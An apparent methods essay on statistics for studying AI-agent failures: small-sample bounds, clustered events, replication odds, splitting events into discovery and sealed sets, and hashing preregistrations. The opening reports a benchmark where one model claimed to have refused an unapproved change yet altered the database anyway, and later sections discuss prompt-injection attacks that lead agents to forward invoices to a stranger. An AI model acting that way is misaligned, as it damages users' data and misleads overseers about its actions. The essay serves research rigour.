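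*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) points out that the rule of three is poor for very small n. With no failures in five trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact formula gives 45.1%. Khurdi needed the exact figure for AgentRelBench, a test of whether AI agents damage business databases. After an agent works on a customer-service or IT task, a program compares the database with its starting state. The program counts damage when the agent has made an irreversible change outside its instructions, whatever the agent reports. In one task, the agent should refuse to advance a system change that lacks a required approval. One model often reported that it had refused but changed the database anyway.

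Khurdi wanted to know whether particular models fail particular tasks every time. If they do, a single trial run would expose the problem. The study included 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks. Of these, 1,040 were development runs, 656 were runs of three held-out models that had not been run on the test before, and 432 were exploratory runs of two of the most advanced models. Most combinations of model and task had 8 or 16 runs, and a few had 32.

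Before running the held-out models, Khurdi fixed a criterion for calling the damage in a combination random. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its damage rate had to lie strictly between 5% and 95%. This requires 4 to 12 damaging runs out of 16, or 5 to 27 out of 32. Five of the held-out combinations produced damage, and four met the criterion. The fifth fell one run short, with 4 damaging runs out of 32.

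None of the five damaging combinations failed every time. This is certain for those five, because a single clean run proves that a combination doesn't always fail. It is only weak evidence about untested combinations. If the five are a random sample of all damaging combinations, up to 45.1% of that larger group could still fail every time.

Khurdi also calculated how often a single run would come out clean even though the combination does produce damage. The average was 80% across 13 development combinations. The plan required at least eight damaging held-out combinations before this statistic could count as confirmed. Khurdi obtained five, with an average of 57.5%, and reported the figure as underpowered. Weaker models caused damage on more tasks, so Khurdi could easily have reached eight by adding them, but declined because this would have satisfied the rule's wording while defeating its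 purpose.

The caution was justified, because the five values range from 25% to 87.5%, and a rough 95% interval for their average runs from 25% to 90%. The registered threshold was 50%, but the wording left unclear how to average the values. Weighting the combinations equally gives the 57.5%, while weighting them by their number of damaging runs gives 49.4%, which is below the threshold. Even with eight combinations and the same spread among the values, the interval would have extended about 22 percentage points on either side of the average.

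### Events that come in groups

Khurdi had 42 damaging held-out runs, but they belonged to only five combinations, and three of those involved the same model. Some events in a set often share a cause, so the number of independent events is smaller than the total.

Suppose the team collected 20 of its pairs in five sessions, each of which was a continuous conversation with the agent and produced four failures. In one session, the agent may have written an unusually long plan, which lengthened the gap before every later instruction. If one pair from that session is a hit, the others probably are too. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if pairs from the same session are no more alike than pairs from different sessions, and 1 if pairs from the same session always have the same result.

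The loss of information follows from the variance of a sum. Let each session contain m pairs, and let each pair's score have variance σ². If the pairs were independent, the variance of the session's total would be mσ². Correlated pairs add a term for each of the m(m − 1) ordered combinations of two different pairs, so the variance is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the **design effect**. Dividing the number of events by it gives the number of independent events that would carry the same information. With four pairs per session and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 pairs carry as much information as eight independent pairs.

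Collecting more failures in the same five sessions would hardly help, because at this correlation five sessions can never provide more information than ten independent pairs.

The exact test produces too many false positives if it ignores how pairs are grouped into sessions. If each session has its own hit rate, drawn at random from a symmetrical beta distribution that produces a within-session correlation of 0.5, a worthless mechanism scores 15 or more out of 20 in 10.6% of tests, instead of 2.1%. To keep the false-positive rate below 2.5%, the team would have to raise the threshold from 15 to 18. It could also treat the session as the unit and count a session as a hit if most of its pairs are hits, tossing a coin for ties. With five sessions, the mechanism would then need a hit in every session to reach the 5% level.

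In practice, the size of ρ depends heavily on what the events share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two collections of test questions. In GSM-Symbolic, which contains school mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers, the correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, which contains programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. By the formula, 100 mathematics problems from ten templates are equivalent to about 13 independent problems, while 40 programming tasks from two projects are equivalent to about 23 independent tasks.

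Repeated runs of agents seem to fall in between. Khurdi reports a correlation of 0.21 for damage among runs of the same model on the same task, across the held-out and advanced models, and quotes 0.48 for task scores in an earlier study. Neither figure transfers directly to matched pairs. The team needs to know how similar the *hits* in a session are, and comparing each failure with a partner on the same task may remove part of what the failures have in common.

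Qiu also tested how well the formula predicts the error of a real evaluation. A model's score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 came from ten templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. On questions Qiu had kept out of the estimate of ρ, the standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.52, while the simple formula predicted 2.77. The prediction was too low because the sample with 100 templates included a large share of the templates available, so its score varied less than it would have with an unlimited supply. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was 3.49.

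A team can't easily repair the problem afterwards, because a set with few groups contains little information about how much groups differ. Qiu tried resampling whole templates or projects. The resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two projects, and never with one project. Widening the intervals with a value of ρ from other data worked much better. On the mathematics problems, the widened intervals contained the true single-attempt score 93% to 98% of the time, but they contained the true chance of at least one success in 16 attempts much less often than they should. The other data must also contain enough groups. Estimates from six source questions gave predictions that ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

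Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations of grouped questions. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction for grouping, did not give correct coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had correct coverage at every sample size they tried.

The team would therefore gain more from running new sessions than from finding new failures in old ones. If it can't run new sessions, it should at least report the number of sessions next to the number of pairs.

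### Repeating a result that barely passed

A team that scored 15 out of 20 in its discovery set has only about an even chance of passing a replication on another 20 sealed pairs, even if nothing about the discovery was biased.

Goodman showed in 1992 that if a study gives a p-value of exactly 0.05, a second study of the same size has a 50% chance of being significant. Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, derives a more general form of this result. If nothing was known about the effect beforehand, the best guess at its true size after the first study is the observed size, and the second result is equally likely to fall above or below it. Since the first result was exactly at the significance threshold, the second has a 50% chance of falling short of it.

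For the team's pairs, the chance of a second score of at least 15 is 54% if every hit rate was equally likely at the start. This is slightly above half because a score of exactly 15 also passes. The real chance is probably lower because of the winner's curse. For example, it is 42% if the true hit rate is 70%.

Goodman thought his result showed that p-values overstate the evidence. Senn accepts the calculation but rejects this conclusion. He argues that if one significant result made a second nearly certain, anticipating the second study would be worth almost as much as running it. He adds that a long series of trials, half of them significant, would be convincing evidence that a treatment works. Senn's argument is stronger, since the 50% applies to a future study of a particular size, and whoever runs that study chooses its size. One failed replication of the same size as the discovery study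 is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism.

Senn's derivation also covers larger replications. Let λ be the standard error of the second study divided by that of the first, and let z be the first result measured in standard errors. The probability that the second study does at least as well is

Φ(z(1 − λ) / √(1 + λ²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. For a result that just reached two-sided 5%, z is 1.96. A second study 2.5 times as large as the first would then be significant 73% of the time, and one four times as large 81% of the time.

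Researchers often choose the size instead by assuming that the observed effect is the true one and calculating how many observations would detect it with 80% power. In *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, Simonsohn (2013) shows why this fails when journals publish only significant results. If the original studies had 50% power, which he calls highly optimistic, replications designed for 80% power actually have 51% on average. In one of his examples, the true difference between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations, but the average published difference from studies with 20 people in each group is 0.78. The same winner's curse inflates this average, but here journals, rather than the team, select the high scores.

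Simonsohn's alternative, from *Small telescopes* (2015), is to make the replication 2.5 times the size of the original. He chose this size to make failures informative, but people sometimes mistake it for the size that gives a true effect an 80% chance of replicating. A failed test does not by itself refute an effect, so Simonsohn asks for one that also shows the effect to be too small for the original study to have detected. His benchmark is an effect that the original had only a 33% chance of detecting.

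The number follows from three steps, here with a bell-curve approximation:

1. An effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting is 1.96 − 0.44 = 1.52 of the original's standard errors.
2. If the true effect is zero, a replication has an 80% chance of ruling out the benchmark, in a one-sided test at 5%, when the benchmark equals 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.49 of the *replication's* standard errors.
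3. The replication's standard error must therefore be smaller by a factor of 2.49/1.52, or 1.64. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so the sample must grow by 1.64², or about 2.7.

At exactly 2.5 times the original, the same approximation gives 78% power, which is close enough for a rule of thumb. The rule doesn't use the observed effect, so an inflated estimate can't distort it.

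With 20 discovery pairs and a bar of 15 hits, the benchmark is a hit rate of about 68%, and the rule requires 50 new pairs. If the mechanism is worthless, a test on 50 pairs would rule out a 68% hit rate about three times in four. The team has only 28 sealed pairs, so a failure on them is more likely to leave the question open than a failure on 50 would be.

Some teams will want to go further after a failure and claim that the mechanism doesn't matter. This is a claim of equivalence to a coin, and it needs more data again. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied a similar claim, that two compressed versions of a language model are equally good. In one comparison, the two versions scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. But they disagreed about 17.7% of the problems, and the disagreements in the two directions nearly cancelled.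 To show that the true difference is under 2 points, Singh calculates, an evaluation would need 2,730 problems:

[(1.645 + 0.842) × √0.1766 / 0.02]² ≈ 2,730

That figure is too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. Showing equivalence takes two one-sided tests, to rule out a large difference in either direction. The formula gives each test an 80% chance of passing, but if the true difference is zero, both pass only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the requirement to about 3,780 problems. By the same calculation, the team would need about 210 pairs to show that its mechanism's hit rate is within ten percentage points of 50%.

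## How should a small set of events be divided?

With 48 matched pairs, all three parts will be small. Each pair the team reads leaves one fewer for the test, and each pair it saves for later leaves one fewer for reading or testing. The team must choose the unit of division before it chooses sizes, because two failures with a common cause can carry information from one part to another if they are placed in different parts.

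### From failures to groups

The team first writes down which failures are eligible. One might be a run in which the agent sent the invoices, the log is complete, and a matching run exists in which the agent ignored the same instruction. The rule shouldn't depend on anything the team may later use as a marker. If the team kept only runs in which the agent "lost track of its task", it would be choosing failures that suit the mechanism it has in mind. A failure without a matching run can't be scored, but it can still go into the discovery set, where reading it may suggest a hypothesis. Any failure someone has already read belongs there too.

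Next, the team should count duplicates as one event. If a run crashes and restarts, for example, the log may contain two nearly identical failures. A program or someone outside the study should search for duplicates, because the team would have to read the transcripts to compare them by eye.

Exact matching can leave near-identical texts in different splits. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrail probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They needed separate prompts for training the probes, setting the alarm threshold and evaluating the result. In the first phase, they removed duplicate texts and shuffled the rest. In the second, they placed each cluster of near-duplicates whole in one split. No two splits shared an identifier or an exact text, but eight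 pairs of prompts in different splits still matched once Shire and Kim ignored capital letters and spacing. Three of those pairs had one prompt in the training split and the other in the evaluation split.

They had a similar problem when they trained copies of a model on public conversations. They first removed 7,598 examples from one collection whose prompts appeared word for word in their frozen data. The check covered only the prompt field, so some evaluation prompts remained elsewhere in the conversations. The team should therefore compare whole transcripts, after removing trivial formatting differences.

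Even a set with no duplicates may contain near-duplicates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, examined whether an AI system had really gained the ability to design RNA molecules that fold into a difficult class of shapes. From a public collection of 251 target shapes, they used or inspected the first 126 while developing the system and kept the other 125 for a follow-up. The two pools shared no identifiers, but 39 of the 125 follow-up targets were exact structural duplicates of targets in the first pool, and 94, including those 39, differed from one by no more than 15%.

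Chen and colleagues then clustered all 251 targets, joining any two within 15% of each other, and discarded every cluster that contained a target they had already used. This left 24 of the 60 clusters, with only 27 targets in them. (Besides the 94 close relatives, four more targets were removed because a chain of intermediate shapes connected them to a used target.) At their previous success rate of about 5%, the researchers could expect 1.4 successes in 27 attempts, which is too few to measure the size of an effect. In all 15 repeated runs on these targets, the system still outperformed one that had optimised its designs against a single folding program, so the direction of the main comparison held.

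For the team with the 48 pairs, two pairs belong to the same group if they share a session, a web page or a successful run, or if their transcripts nearly match. If pair A shares a page with pair B, and B shares a session with C, then all three belong to the same group. Linking on too many features can merge the whole set into one group. The team then has to drop the features least likely to affect the result and report which ones it dropped.

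Suppose the 48 pairs came from 12 sessions with four failures each, and the team assigns pairs individually, 20 to discovery and 20 to the sealed set. Each sealed pair then has an 82% chance of sharing a session with at least one discovery pair, so about 16 of the 20 are affected. If pairs from the same session tend to agree, a worthless mechanism that did well in discovery will tend to do well on the sealed pairs too. The team can prevent this by assigning whole sessions, five to discovery, five to the sealed set and two to the reserve. Sealed pairs from the same session will still resemble each other, so the test must also account for the grouping.

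### Assigning the groups

Randomly dividing a small set can produce lopsided parts. If four of the 48 pairs involve payments and the team assigns pairs at random, there is an 11% chance that none of the four is among the 20 sealed pairs, in which case the test would provide no evidence about payments. To avoid this, the team can stratify, which means sorting the groups into categories and dividing each category separately.

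A small set can be stratified on only a few variables. With three agents, two kinds of task and two page lengths, 48 pairs fall into 12 categories averaging four pairs each, which is too few to divide evenly if groups are kept whole. A set of that size can usually support one or two variables, which should be the ones most likely to change the hit rate.

The sets often differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues measured how easy each RNA target was by generating 60 random sequences compatible with its shape and checking whether any of them folded into it. At least one did for half of the 60 targets they had tuned their system on, but for only 15% of the 27 clean targets. Part of any difference in success rates between those pools is therefore due to difficulty.

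Within each category, the team shuffles the groups and fills the three parts in turn. Outsiders can repeat the shuffle if the team uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The team hashes each group's identifier together with a fixed phrase, sorts the groups by the resulting numbers, and fills the parts in that order. The phrase should come from something outside the team's control, such as the next lottery draw, because a team that could choose it might try several and keep the division it liked.

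The team could instead seal every group whose number falls below a cutoff. Adding groups later would not change the earlier assignments, but the number of groups sealed would depend on chance. With 48 independent pairs, a cutoff meant to seal 20 could easily seal anywhere from 14 to 26, so sorting is better for a small set.

Each failure stays with its matched non-event, because someone who reads one of the two runs learns a lot about the other.

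Finally, the team records which groups went where, along with the date and the phrase, before anyone reads another transcript. It makes the draw only once. Shire and Kim redivided their benign prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results, because the threshold depended heavily on which prompts were used to set it. A team with a sealed set can't do this, since every new division would mix events that people have read with events they haven't.

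### How many pairs to read and how many to seal

To succeed, the team has to identify the right mechanism in the discovery set, and that mechanism then has to pass the test on the sealed set. Reading more pairs makes the team more likely to identify the right mechanism, but it leaves fewer sealed pairs, so the mechanism is less likely to pass.

Suppose the team holds back 8 pairs as a reserve and divides the other 40. It will consider 20 independent candidates, one of which is a true mechanism with a hit rate of 80%, while the other 19 are worthless. It takes the candidate with the highest discovery score to the sealed set, and a tie for first place counts as a failure to pick. Let X be the true mechanism's score on n discovery pairs and Y the score of one worthless candidate. The probability that the true mechanism comes out on top is

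Σ (k from 1 to n) P(X = k) × P(Y < k)^19

The table multiplies this by the power of the sealed test, whose false positive rate is limited to 2.5%. The example again assumes independent pairs.

| Discovery pairs | Sealed pairs | Pass bar | Chance of picking the true mechanism | Chance that it passes | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 47% |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 61% |
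| 28 | 12 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 49% |

With 12 discovery pairs, the team has an excellent test but will often test the wrong mechanism, while with 28 it will usually have the right mechanism but the test will miss it nearly half the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss instead of counting them as failures raises the middle figure to 65%, and the even split remains the best of the three.

The exact split matters a little, because hits come in whole numbers. The best split of the 40 pairs is 23 for discovery and 17 sealed, which succeeds 62% of the time. Requiring 13 hits out of 17 gives a false-positive rate of 2.45%, which uses almost all of the permitted 2.5%.

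The best split also depends on how many candidates the team considers and how strong the true mechanism is.

| Candidates | True hit rate | 12 discovery, 28 sealed | 20 and 20 | 28 discovery, 12 sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 73% | 54% |
| 20 | 80% | 47% | 61% | 49% |
| 100 | 80% | 24% | 42% | 41% |
| 20 | 90% | 81% | 96% | 88% |
| 20 | 70% | 14% | 17% | 14% |

A longer list of candidates calls for more discovery pairs, because at least one worthless candidate is more likely to score well by luck. With 5 candidates, the best division is 15 discovery pairs and 25 sealed ones, which succeeds 75% of the time. With 100 candidates, it is 23 and 17, which succeeds only 46% of the time. The strength of the mechanism matters more than the division. All three divisions work well at a hit rate of 90%, but none does at 70%. No other division would help much at 70%, since the sealed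 test alone needs 49 pairs for 80% power and the team has only 48 in total.

The calculation is biased toward small discovery sets in one respect, because it assumes that the true mechanism is among the candidates however few pairs the team reads. Someone who has read only 12 transcripts may never think of that mechanism. A team that is unsure should start from an even split and, if it adjusts the split, put a few more pairs in the discovery set.

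### Simulations from economics

Social scientists have studied the same choice with larger samples. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, propose that a third party randomly divide a dataset and give the researchers only one part. The researchers explore that part, choose their tests, and run them once on the other part. Fafchamps and Labonne advise stratifying the division if the researchers want to study particular subgroups.

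They compared this method with a pre-analysis plan, a list of tests that researchers register before they see any data and then run on the whole sample. In their main simulation, a treatment affects only one of 100 outcomes. The plan can include 10 outcomes, and the researchers include the affected one with probability ψ. With the split sample, the researchers test all 100 outcomes on the training half, then retest the significant ones on the other half. Both methods correct for the number of tests by making each test stricter.

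If the treatment changes the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, the split sample has over 80% power with 3,000 or more observations. It beats the plan with more than about 700 observations if ψ is 25%, more than 1,500 if ψ is 50%, and more than 2,300 if ψ is 75%. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, it needs at least 10,000 observations for 80% power. An even split did better than 30/70 or 70/30 at every sample size they tried. They also simulated data in clusters of 20, assigning whole clusters to one half or the other. With a correlation of 0.05 within clusters, the sample needed for 80% power at an effect of 0.2 rose from about 3,000 to about 5,000.

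Fafchamps and Labonne do not recommend splitting the sample when treatments are so expensive that the sample has to be small. That advice may not apply to a team with 48 failures if the mechanism it is testing has an 80% hit rate, which is a much stronger effect than any they simulated. Such a mechanism will score on average 2.7 standard errors above 50% on 20 pairs. In their simulation with an effect of 0.2, each half of the data gives an equally strong signal when the total is 1,440 observations. At that size, their formula gives the split sample about 40% power.

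The team's 61% is higher mainly because it tests only one mechanism on the sealed set. In the simulation, researchers retest about six outcomes on average, so each must meet a stricter threshold. The warning is therefore too broad for a team that looks for strong mechanisms and tests only one, but it is right for mechanisms with a hit rate of 70% or less.

Anderson and Magruder (2017), in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, instead recommend using only 15% of the data for exploration if all the hypotheses are equally plausible and equally interesting. Researchers would then test almost every hypothesis on the remaining data, dropping only those whose exploratory estimate is within 0.2 standard errors of zero. The exploratory data also indicate the likely direction of each effect, so these tests can be one-sided. In simulations with 500 observations, this approach achieved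 about 90% of the power of a pre-analysis plan that included every hypothesis.

In their comparison, the complete plan had about 2.2 times the power of the even split for 20 hypotheses and a true effect of 2.5 standard errors in the full sample. They chose effects of this size after surveying 61 published field experiments, whose featured results had a median of 2.6 standard errors.

Anderson and Magruder explain the disagreement by noting that Fafchamps and Labonne varied the size of the training sample and the threshold for passing on a hypothesis, but never combined a small sample with a lenient threshold. The two papers also make opposite assumptions about what researchers can foresee. Anderson and Magruder's comparison assumes that the plan includes every hypothesis, so exploration can only remove hypotheses from it. If the team could write down all 20 candidates before reading anything,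 it could test every one on all 40 pairs with a bar of 30 hits, and the true mechanism would pass 84% of the time.

But this team gets its candidates from the transcripts, so the even split suits it better. An exploratory share of 15% would give it 6 of the 40 pairs. With so few, the team would be unlikely to come up with the right mechanism and could hardly distinguish it from 19 others.

### Testing one hypothesis on all the data

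Researchers often start with one hypothesis they already take seriously and expect to find others along the way. Anderson and Magruder recommend a hybrid approach for this case. The researchers register their main hypotheses in advance and test them on the full sample. They look for further hypotheses in an exploratory sample of about 35%, and carry forward those whose estimates are at least 1.6 standard errors from zero. The correction for multiple tests covers both the registered and the exploratory hypotheses together.

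The simulations covered 2,112 combinations of settings. In 64% of the combinations most like real field experiments, the hybrid had more power than a plan that listed every hypothesis, and in 86% it had more power than a plan limited to the main ones. It helped most when effects were modest and few of the other hypotheses were true.

They also reanalysed a development programme in Sierra Leone. The original researchers had registered 12 hypotheses and found significant effects for three, all concerning the public goods the programme was meant to provide. Anderson and Magruder kept those 12 and searched the rest of a list of 207 with the hybrid method, assigning whole villages to one sample or the other. They found an average of 5.3 significant effects across 500 random divisions. The hybrid therefore finds more effects, but nobody knows which of the 207 are real, so the reanalysis can't show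 that the additional findings are correct.

The team could use the hybrid if it had a mechanism from an earlier study. It might divide its 2.5% false-positive rate equally between that registered mechanism and one it finds by reading. The registered mechanism would need 28 hits on the 40 pairs outside the reserve, which it would get 96% of the time if its true hit rate were 80%. The new mechanism would need 16 hits on the 20 sealed pairs instead of 15, which would lower its power from 80% to 63%.

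The team should run the full-sample test and the sealed test together, after it has finished with the discovery set. Fafchamps and Labonne suggest that researchers could receive the results for registered hypotheses along with the training sample, but here that would reveal information about the sealed pairs. If the team learned that the registered mechanism scored 27 out of 40, and then counted 11 hits in its own 20 discovery pairs, it could work out by subtraction that the sealed pairs contained 16. It would then know something about how any new mechanism related to the registered one would score on the sealed pairs.

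### How large should the reserve be?

Without the 8-pair reserve, the team could use 23 pairs for discovery and seal 25, which would raise its chance of finding and confirming the 80% mechanism from 62% to 73%.

A test on 8 pairs is weak. With a 2.5% limit on false positives, only a perfect score passes, and a mechanism that predicts pairs with 80% accuracy achieves that 17% of the time. With a 5% limit, 7 correct predictions are enough, so the same mechanism passes 50% of the time and one with 90% accuracy passes 81% of the time.

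The team should therefore start by naming the later question that the reserve is meant to answer. If it can't name one, it shouldn't keep a reserve. The reserve needs as many pairs as a sealed set would, which is 12 for a mechanism that is right on 90% of pairs and 20 for one that is right on 80%. With fewer than 6 pairs, even a perfect score can't pass a test at the 2.5% level. If the later question concerns only some of the events, such as those from one agent, only those pairs count towards the total.

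A reserve that is too small to use alone can still be worth keeping if the team expects more failures. Eight reserved pairs and 12 new ones make a test set of 20, if the team states in advance that it will combine them and nobody reads either group before the test.

### When there are too few events for three parts

When the mechanism is strong, a reasonable minimum for a three-part split is 52 pairs, with 20 for discovery, 20 sealed and 12 in reserve. The team has 48, which would leave only 8 in reserve. Unless the team has a definite use for those 8, it should divide the set in two.

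The next table shows how far a two-part division can go. It again assumes 20 candidates and a true hit rate of 80%.

| Total pairs | Best division (discovery and sealed) | Chance of finding and confirming the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 and 12 | 29% |
| 32 | 15 and 17 | 47% |
| 40 | 23 and 17 | 62% |
| 48 | 23 and 25 | 73% |

With fewer than about 35 pairs, the team is more likely than not to fail, even if a strong mechanism exists and is on its list. It would do better to read all the pairs, report the mechanism as exploratory, and seal the next failures it collects. But if someone proposed the mechanism before seeing any of the events, the team can test it on every pair.

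These totals are for independent pairs. If the 48 pairs came from 12 sessions of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each session, they would carry about as much information as 19 independent pairs. That is fewer than in the smallest set in the table, so the team should then leave its set undivided.

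## What keeps a replication set sealed?

Suppose the team with the 48 matched pairs uses 20 for discovery, seals 20 and keeps 8 in reserve. A mechanism that predicts no better than chance would reach the required 15 hits on the sealed pairs only 2.1% of the time, if nothing about those pairs influenced the team's choice of mechanism or test.

Mahato and Dhungana (2026), in *ProxyGuard*, measured the effect of selecting and testing on the same records. They study stand-in datasets, such as synthetic records released in place of private ones, and ask whether models developed on a stand-in work well enough on the real population. In each of 5,000 simulated trials, they took 20 inadequate stand-ins and picked the one that looked best on a set of target records. The chosen stand-in passed in 43.5% of trials when tested on the same records, but in only 3.1% when tested on fresh ones. The higher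 rate is close to the 47% chance of getting at least one pass in 20 independent tries at 3.1% each.

In that simulation, the records leaked completely. Most real leaks are smaller and harder to notice.

### How information gets out

Some leaks happen before the replication set exists. Someone has to confirm each failure, and a tester who does this by reading transcripts will have seen all 48 before the team divides them into discovery and replication sets. The team can avoid this by having a program search the agent's outgoing mail for a message to the stranger. The testers can then check the program's results on the discovery set.

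Labelling can also break the seal. Finding the agent's last restatement of its task takes judgement, and an annotator who knows the hypothesis may settle doubtful cases in its favour. If 4 of the 20 sealed pairs are doubtful and the annotator turns all of them into hits, a worthless mechanism needs only 11 hits from the other 16 to reach the threshold of 15. Its chance of passing rises from 2.1% to 10.5%. Cutting every transcript off at the planted instruction prevents this, because the annotator can't tell which of the two runs failed.

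Preprocessing can leak information even if nobody calculates a hit rate. If the team looks at all 48 pairs before deciding to drop runs with repeated page visits, the sealed pairs have influenced the test. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, disclose a similar problem in their study of whether language models improve when they revise their own answers. After auditing their first results, they added a rule that admits a combination of model and task only if a program can extract enough of the answers. The rule is sensible, but they added it in response to failures they had already seen, and they say this limitation applies to every analysis of the admitted combinations.

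Even a summary of the sealed results can reveal too much. Suppose the team has two independent, worthless versions of its marker, and a colleague mentions which one does better on the sealed pairs without sharing any transcripts or scores. Choosing that version raises the false-positive rate from 2.1% to 4.1%. Choosing the best of four raises it to 8.0%.

Finally, an earlier project may have used the same events. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four preregistered studies of harnesses (the prompts, settings and parsing rules around a language model). Some of their questions came from a benchmark on ageing that they had already used in a case study. They therefore excluded 147 replication rows and 371 test rows that the case study had held out and later run. They also excluded 7 replication rows whose answers a mistaken upload had exposed. In a separate analysis,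 they restored all these rows to see whether the exclusions mattered. In the first study, no such robustness check changed more than 3 of the 31 main verdicts it covered.

A language model may also have seen the events in its training data. Xu and Chen tested models on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known when the models were trained, and warn that a good score may reflect memory. The same problem arises if the team publishes its failures and later asks a newer model to explain them.

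### From a promise to new events

The weakest seal is a promise not to look at the replication set. It takes no setup and may be enough for one careful person working for a week. But it doesn't stop a search tool from returning lines from sealed transcripts, and it gives outsiders no evidence that the researchers kept it.

Storing the sealed pairs in separate files, preferably outside the project folder, prevents many accidents, such as a script loading them along with every other transcript in the folder. Anyone with access can still open the files, usually without leaving a trace, and copies may remain in backups or in the tool that collected the pairs.

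The team could also encrypt the labels that record which run in each pair failed. This lets people process the sealed transcripts without knowing how the pairs will score. Encrypting the labels alone would achieve little in this example, because a complete transcript shows whether the agent forwarded the invoices. The team would also have to encrypt everything after the planted instruction. Even the text left unencrypted could influence the choice of marker, for instance by showing that gaps are seldom longer than 500 words. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the labels at any time, a risk the team can reduce by splitting the key between two people.

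The loader, the program that reads the data for analysis, can block access to the sealed set until the team has stored a frozen plan in a system that keeps the history of changes. This prevents the team from testing too early or under a plan edited since the freeze. It doesn't stop someone from editing the loader or opening the files with another program. It also doesn't stop the team from running the test and then freezing a better plan, unless the loader records every opening.

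An outside custodian can hold the sealed pairs so that the team has no access to them. The custodian receives the frozen scoring code, runs it once and returns the number of hits. Fafchamps and Labonne proposed that economists give this role to a third party. The custodian can't erase what the team saw before it handed over the files, or find copies the team kept. Debugging can also leak information, since an error message may include text from the transcript that caused it, so the team should debug its code on discovery pairs in the same format.

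The strongest safeguard is to test on events that didn't exist at the time of the freeze, because nobody can have read them. Researchers did this when they preregistered a test for the next eligible language model. Xu and Chen call that a stronger standard than their own, since their freeze fixed the rules but could not rule out earlier tuning to the models they used. However, collecting new failures takes many attacks. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, a team needs about 2,000 attacks to get 20 failures. People who know the mechanism could also design attacks that suit it, for example by placing the planted instruction at the bottom of very long pages. The freeze should therefore include the procedure for generating the attacks.

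### What a hash proves

A freeze is the dated, unalterable record of the mechanism, the scoring code and the pass bar that the team makes before breaking the seal. To show later that nobody altered the record, the team can run its file through a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. If the team publishes the string on Monday and opens the sealed set on Tuesday, anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and confirm that the file hasn't changed since Monday.

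The hash doesn't prove that the team hadn't read the sealed pairs by Monday. It doesn't prove the date either, unless the team published the hash somewhere it can't backdate, because people can set the clocks on their own computers. It also doesn't prove that there was only one freeze. A team could publish hashes for 20 worthless mechanisms, test them all, and reveal only the file for one that passed. If the mechanisms were independent, at least one would pass 34% of the time. Readers therefore need to see every freeze the team registered.

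Publishing a hash can break the seal if the hashed file has few possible contents. Suppose the file lists only which run failed in each of the 20 sealed pairs. There are 2^20 possible lists, or about a million, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within seconds and find the one that matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping that string secret until the test.

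A hash also preserves mistakes. In Xu and Chen's case study, the program that questioned the model had been sending it the correct answers as part of the conversation. The gain they were studying replicated on a second set of questions, but that set couldn't expose the error because every call contained it. Xu and Chen later inserted known defects into a pipeline, one at a time, to see whether replication would reproduce the distortion. It did in 9 of the 20 cases that could be evaluated. In 7 of those 9, the design determined the quantity they measured, so only the other two are informative.

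The order of events matters as much as the hash. Xu and Chen froze their first study on September 30, 2026, at 06:53:11 UTC, before running any replication or test question. In their fourth study, they did not commit hashes of the prompts before the first replication call, so they report all of that study's results as descriptive. This is strict, since a late hash isn't evidence that anyone changed a prompt, but a late hash can't rule out an earlier change.

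### Three studies of simulated fluids

*Readable Is Not Steerable* shows how several of these safeguards work together. It reports three studies of whether physical quantities organise the internal representations of neural networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. One of these quantities is enstrophy, which measures how intensely the fluid swirls.

In the first study, only a promise protected the 426 simulated flows in the two test sets. The author committed the hypotheses before training any network, saw results on separate validation data, and then opened both test sets in a single run. The main hypothesis failed. However, a network trained to predict the fluid's velocity had an internal direction that tracked enstrophy with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.51 for an untrained network. This would have met the preregistered threshold, but the author had not predicted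 it for this network, and therefore labeled the result post hoc, retired the test sets, and investigated it on 1,006 new flows.

That investigation produced the hypotheses for the second study, which enforced its seal in code. The loader opened the sealed set of 1,005 flows only if the frozen evaluation script had set a particular flag and the named preregistration was committed and unmodified. The author also committed the SHA-256 hash of every checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network) that the script would score, to prevent anyone from training many networks and reporting only those that did well.

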